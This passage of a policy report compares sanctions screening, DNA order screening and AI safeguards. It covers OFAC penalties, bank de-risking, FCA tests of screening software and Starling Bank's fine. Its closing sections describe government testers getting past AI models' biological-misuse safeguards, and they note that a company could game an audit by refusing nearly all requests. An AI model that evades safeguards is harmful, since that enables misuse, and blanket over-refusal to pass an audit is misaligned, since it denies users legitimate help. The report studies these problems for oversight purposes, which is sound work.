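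The cause is unconfirmed. Anthropic had not commented when Meduza published its article, and its published policy restricts access by location and ownership but does not mention an individual's citizenship. The timing suggests that the passports played a part, but there are other possible explanations. Anthropic introduced the checks for accounts with signs of fraud or abuse, so it may already have suspected some of these users. Others may have opened their accounts in Russia, which is a ground for a ban wherever the user lives now. Russian passport holders who passed the check would also have had little reason to post about it. Some users with Chinese passports did pass, although China is also an unsupported country.

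Whatever the cause, the users had too little information to respond. The user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team blamed "a large number of signals associated with your account" and cited the usage policy, but did not say what he had done. Had he known the reason, he could have sent proof of where he lived if the problem was his nationality, or explained when he moved if it was an old login from Russia. Another user appealed without success.

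Anthropic has a reasonable argument for keeping some of its signals secret, since a fraudster who knew which ones had exposed an account could avoid them next time. But it could name the general ground for a ban, such as location, payment or content, without revealing how it detected the problem. The government does something similar when it gives a person on the No Fly List an unclassified summary.

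### Refused DNA customers

If a DNA supplier refuses a laboratory's order, the laboratory has no formal right of appeal, because HHS did not include one in its 2010 guidance. But it can ask what caused the alert and send more evidence, such as a biosafety approval, a reference from a colleague or an explanation of what the sequence does. This probably resolves many misunderstandings, since the supplier wants the sale. If the supplier still refuses, the laboratory can try another one.

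The November 2026 policy makes a refusal more serious. Approved suppliers may all use the same few verified screeners, so a false match at one supplier could recur at the next. If a supplier later accepts that a flagged order was harmless, that decision will not by itself correct the report the screener has already sent to federal authorities. NIST, which will set the reporting procedures, could require screeners to send a correction.

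## Penalties and outside testing

Appeals reveal false matches one person at a time. A missed match usually stays hidden until a regulator investigates or somebody tests the screen. The penalty a firm expects for missing a match strongly influences how strictly it screens.

### Fines without knowledge

US sanctions law imposes strict liability, so OFAC can fine a firm for missing a match even if the firm did not know it was dealing with a listed person. Ignorance of the rules is no defence either, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*, though OFAC considers it when deciding how to respond.

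In February 2026 IMG Academy, a Florida boarding school for young athletes, agreed to pay OFAC $1.72 million. It had enrolled the children of two people whom OFAC had put on the SDN List for supporting a Mexican drug cartel. The school signed yearly contracts with the parents and took their tuition payments, often through third parties in Mexico. OFAC (2026) accepted that the school "may have lacked actual knowledge" of the listings. But the parents had given full names that matched their entries on the list, and the school had not screened them. OFAC called this reckless disregard. Mintz's *Independent Schools and OFAC Enforcement* (2026) warns schools that the rules can apply even when a listed party is only indirectly involved.

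### How OFAC sets a penalty

The maximum civil penalty for each violation under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC (2025) set the dollar figure in January 2025. Agencies normally raise their penalties for inflation every year, but White House budget director Vought (2026) told them in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had left them without the necessary price data. Wilful violations are also crimes, and the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile allow a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

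Few firms pay the maximum penalty. OFAC starts from a base penalty, which depends on whether the firm reported the violation before OFAC learned of it and whether the case was "egregious". In deciding whether a case is egregious, OFAC gives most weight to whether the firm acted wilfully or recklessly and whether it knew what it was doing, according to JD Supra.

Suppose the bank in the invented example had missed the match and sent $8,000 to Antun Velik, the listed man. The base penalty would be one of these:

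| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| The bank reported it first | $4,000 (half the payment) | $188,850 (half the maximum) |
| The bank did not | $10,000 (from a schedule based on the size of the payment) | $377,700 (the maximum) |

OFAC can then adjust the figure. Under its compliance framework, a sound programme includes management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training. A firm with an effective programme can expect more favourable treatment, but no fixed discount. Self-disclosure has a more predictable effect, because under OFAC's guidelines it cuts the base penalty by at least half.

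IMG Academy narrowly missed that reduction. It told OFAC about the violations as soon as it discovered them, but OFAC had already opened an investigation. If the disclosure had counted, the base penalty would have been no more than $860,000. The school also cooperated, had a clean record and set up a compliance programme, but OFAC weighed these points against its recklessness, and the school paid the full base amount. The settlement was still about 1 percent of the maximum. The case fell under a separate law on drug traffickers, which allows a penalty of up to $1,876,699 for each violation, and OFAC counted 89.

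The largest penalties tend to go to firms that knowingly violate sanctions. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a recent set of OFAC enforcement actions totaled $266 million, of which $215 million was a single penalty against the investment firm GVA Capital. OFAC found that GVA had knowingly managed an investment for a sanctioned Russian billionaire. A bank that screens carefully and misses one name is therefore unlikely to face a ruinous fine. But its compliance staff can't be sure of that in advance, and they must also consider the cost of an investigation and the bad publicity.

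### Why banks refuse whole groups of customers

A bank that wrongly refuses a customer loses some business and rarely pays a penalty. The customer bears most of the harm, so banks have a reason to drop groups of customers who are expensive to check, even if nearly all of them are honest.

Suppose a bank earns $5,000 a year from a money transfer company's account and spends $4,000 checking its payments. The bank also thinks there is a one in 500 chance each year that the account will lead to a $1 million penalty, an expected cost of $2,000 a year. On these invented figures, the account loses $1,000 a year, so the bank closes it. If better matching halved the cost of the checks, the account would make $1,000 a year. False matches can therefore lead a bank to close customers' accounts even when it correctly clears every match.

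This practice is known as de-risking, and charities that work abroad have complained about it for years. A 2017 survey of 305 American charities, conducted for the Charity & Security Network, found that about two-thirds of those working abroad had trouble with banks. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, affecting 37 percent, while about 6 percent had lost an account. Most of the problems were therefore slow or difficult payments, which a count of closed accounts would miss.

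Remittance companies, which send migrants' earnings home, have had more trouble keeping bank accounts. In 2018 GAO reported on interviews with 12 companies that served Haiti, Liberia, Nepal or Somalia. All 12 had lost banking relationships over the previous decade, and all four that served Somalia had turned to channels outside the banks, such as cash couriers. Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common the problem was, but they show how strict screening can defeat its own purpose by pushing transfers into cash, which nobody screens against the SDN List.

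Sanctions are only part of the cause. Banks also have to comply with anti-money-laundering rules, and small remittance companies earn them little. The Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking concluded that profitability was the main factor. The rules can still be partly to blame, since the cost of compliance helps make such accounts unprofitable.

Governments have mostly responded by reducing the legal risk of particular payments. In December 2022 the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes, and OFAC issued general licences for similar work under many of its own programmes. A bank that handles a licensed payment does not break the law, but its staff still have to spend time deciding whether the payment qualifies. These measures therefore reduce the expected penalty more than they reduce the cost of checking.

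British officials have also warned banks against being too cautious. Pritchard (2023), in *Calibrating controls to build confident markets*, said that British politicians and other public figures should generally count as lower risk than foreign ones, and that careless use of the rules could exclude them and their families from financial services "through no fault of their own". Pritchard, then an executive director of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's main financial regulator, promised action against banks that persistently got this wrong. Such action would give banks some reason to avoid false suspicion, but they still have a much clearer idea of what a missed match could cost them.

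### Whether AI companies and DNA suppliers have the same incentives

An American AI company that sells a subscription to someone on the SDN List is strictly liable, much as a bank is, unless an exemption or licence covers the service. There is no comparable schedule of fines for answering a dangerous request. The company might face a lawsuit or lose public trust if it does, but a researcher whom it wrongly refuses can also cancel a subscription and go to a competitor, so the company has a commercial reason to keep false matches down.

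The government can change that balance quickly, as it did with the June 2026 order on Fable 5. One order does not establish a pattern, but a company that has lost its main product for more than two weeks has a strong reason to prefer false matches to missed ones.

The AI customers most exposed to de-risking are probably those who bring in little money but take time to vet, such as security researchers who work alone. A large company can negotiate for access or supply more evidence.

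DNA suppliers have traditionally had a reason to be lenient, because refusing an order loses them a sale and, before the November 2026 policy, no general federal penalty applied to filling a dangerous one. The new funding penalties fall mainly on buyers, although a supplier that lost its approved status could also lose federally funded business. The fines in the proposed EU Biotech Act would bring suppliers closer to the position of banks. If a biologist has to spend an hour reviewing a $100 order from someone with no institutional affiliation, the supplier may decide to stop serving such customers.

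### How the FCA tests sanctions screening

Violations can be penalized only if someone discovers them. The FCA also looks for weak screening before a listed person gets through. In July 2022 it said it had begun rolling out a tool that tests firms' software directly, according to an article by two KPMG employees for UK Finance, a banking trade body.

The test works like this:

1. The FCA gives the firm a synthetic data set, built to test whether the firm's software recognises people and organisations on the real UK sanctions list.
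2. The firm runs the data through its own screening system.
3. The FCA compares the resulting alerts with the ones it expected.
4. It uses the results to choose which firms to visit.

Some of the names match the list exactly and others differ slightly, for example in spelling. Because the FCA knows which records should trigger an alert, it can detect missed matches, which banks cannot do by looking at their own alerts. Regulation Tomorrow reported in 2023 that the FCA was also in the late stages of developing a similar tool for payment systems. Pritchard said the FCA had carried out 352 proactive sanctions assessments in the previous financial year, nearly four times as many as the year before.

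The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023) reported the first detailed findings, covering more than 90 firms. Some systems raised no alert for certain names on the UK list, and some firms could not reasonably explain why. Other systems missed people after only minor changes to their names. Some were so sensitive that they gave already busy staff large numbers of false matches, which made mistakes in reviewing alerts more likely.

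By May 2026 the FCA had assessed over 150 firms. Its *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that 90 percent of alerts correctly identified the listed party when names matched exactly, and 75 percent when they varied slightly. Both figures improved during the testing.

Taken literally, these percentages measure precision and do not show how many listed names the systems missed. But the FCA presents them as evidence of how well firms identified listed parties, so it may have meant that 90 percent of the exact names produced a correct alert. If so, the firms missed one exact name in ten, which is a poor result because exact names are the easiest to match. Huyut's test software found every exact match.

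Many of the faults had causes other than difficult spelling. Including a title such as "Dr" could lower a name's score below the threshold. Some systems left out one-word names or names containing digits by default, and some very long names exceeded a character limit and failed without an alert. Several firms had to ask their software vendor why a name had not triggered an alert.

Without outside tests, these faults can last for years. Among firms that reported screening their customers repeatedly, 95 percent had found no true matches among their clients since 2022. For payments, the figure was 98 percent. Many of these firms probably have no listed customers, but a firm with broken software would also find no matches, so years without a match are no evidence that the screening works.

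KPMG points out that the FCA does not tailor the test to each firm, and that low scores often result from how a firm ran the data rather than from a fault in its live system. KPMG sells advice on such tests, so it has an interest in persuading banks that they need help interpreting them, but the technical point is reasonable. The FCA's published results also give no false-alert rate for ordinary customers. A bank could improve its detection score by lowering its threshold, but its staff would then have far more innocent people to clear.

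A bank whose software scores well in testing can also still make mistakes after an alert. In one FCA case, a bank's software correctly flagged a newly sanctioned person, but the bank processed or released transactions before it had restricted the account. In another, analysts under pressure to meet internal targets skipped a mandatory escalation and let through salary payments linked to a listed person's ships. To catch such mistakes, a test would have to follow each planted match until the payment is frozen.

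### Starling Bank

Starling, a British app-based bank, grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. From July 2017 its software compared individual customers only with people on the UK sanctions list who were British citizens or lived in Britain. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), these were 39 of the 3,088 people and organisations on the list, or 1.3 percent.

The bank had several chances to notice:

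- In March 2021 the FCA wrote to Starling that it was screening customers only against people with known links to Britain. The bank's written policy claimed that it used the British, EU, UN and US lists.
- In February 2022, as sanctions on Russia expanded, the FCA reminded Starling and thousands of other firms to screen against the latest full UK list.
- From July 2022 the system produced no sanctions alerts at all for individual customers. The bank did not regularly track the number of alerts, and seven months passed before an internal review noticed.

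That review identified the fault on 30 January 2023. Starling corrected the settings by 10 February and rescreened its 3.5 million active customers in two weeks, which produced about 48,000 alerts. It found that at least one listed person had opened an account.

A simple test would have exposed the problem in 2017. Entering 100 names chosen at random from the list would have produced about one alert on average. Starling had no procedure for testing its screening, either when it installed the software or afterwards, and no record that anyone had tested it.

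Payments took much longer to recheck. Starling had been screening them with a tool designed for screening customers, and it had not screened all of its international payments. Its review of nearly four million past payments lasted until September 2024 and raised 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments. It found some potential sanctions breaches, which Starling reported to the authorities. A much more selective check at the time of payment would have spared the bank most of that work.

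The FCA fined Starling £28,959,426 in September 2024. The total included £959,426 in profits and interest that the bank had to give up, and the rest was a £40 million penalty reduced by 30 percent because the bank agreed to settle. The fine was for poor screening and for opening 54,359 accounts for high-risk customers after Starling had agreed, in September 2021, not to open any while it improved its controls.

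The FCA fined Starling for inadequate controls and, unlike OFAC, did not need to prove that any particular payment broke sanctions law. A bank with defective software and no listed customers would escape an OFAC fine by luck, but the FCA could still penalise it. This gives firms a reason to test their screening even if they think a listed customer is unlikely.

### What American state laws require of AI developers

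Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and all three focus on how developers manage risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain what part outside evaluators played. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

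The developer still chooses its safeguards. If it promises to run a classifier on every request and then switches the classifier off, California may be able to penalise it. A company that made a vaguer promise would be less likely to break it. Finding a way past a filter in a test doesn't automatically count as a critical incident, since the law's main definitions require actual harm. Regulators may therefore not hear about a weakness that researchers found before anyone misused it.

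New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to publish frameworks and gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and goes further on outside checks by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. According to Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require such audits.

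None of the three laws requires companies to verify their users' identities or screen their requests. The EU's AI Act comes closer because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The accompanying code of practice gives examples of how to do so, including filtering inputs and outputs and limiting access to vetted users. Developers can choose other measures that address the risk well enough.

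The usefulness of the Illinois audits will depend on whether auditors test the safeguards or mainly read documents about them. Starling's policy would have looked sound to an auditor who did not compare it with the software. In an equivalent test of an AI company, auditors would send prohibited requests to the model that customers use. They should also send harmless requests from fields such as medicine and security, or a company could pass by refusing nearly everything.

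### Government tests of AI safeguards

Two government bodies have done much of the official testing of AI safeguards: Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, which will also verify DNA screeners. Both have relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. Some of their other tests measure what a model can do with its safeguards switched off. These help to show how much harm a missed match could cause, but not how often the safeguards miss one.

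In September 2025 Anthropic described how both bodies had tested its classifiers over the previous year. Experts from the two bodies had access to early versions and found several weaknesses. Anthropic responded to one of them by restructuring its safeguards instead of just blocking that method. OpenAI reported at about the same time that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Both companies chose what to publish about their own products, but they had little reason to invent unflattering results.

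The British institute reported in December 2025 that its testers had found ways past the safeguards of every system they examined, though doing so was getting harder. Experts needed about ten minutes to get past the biological safeguards of one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

Time is a better measure for AI models than the FCA's percentages would be. A sanctions list has a fixed number of entries, so a bank's software either recognises a name or does not. An attacker can keep rewording a request to an AI model, and a fixed set of test questions would soon become too easy for the classifier. But the British institute's figure comes from tests by skilled people with plenty of support, so it does not measure how many ordinary users get through. It also leaves out false matches, so part of the increase could come from blocking more harmless requests.
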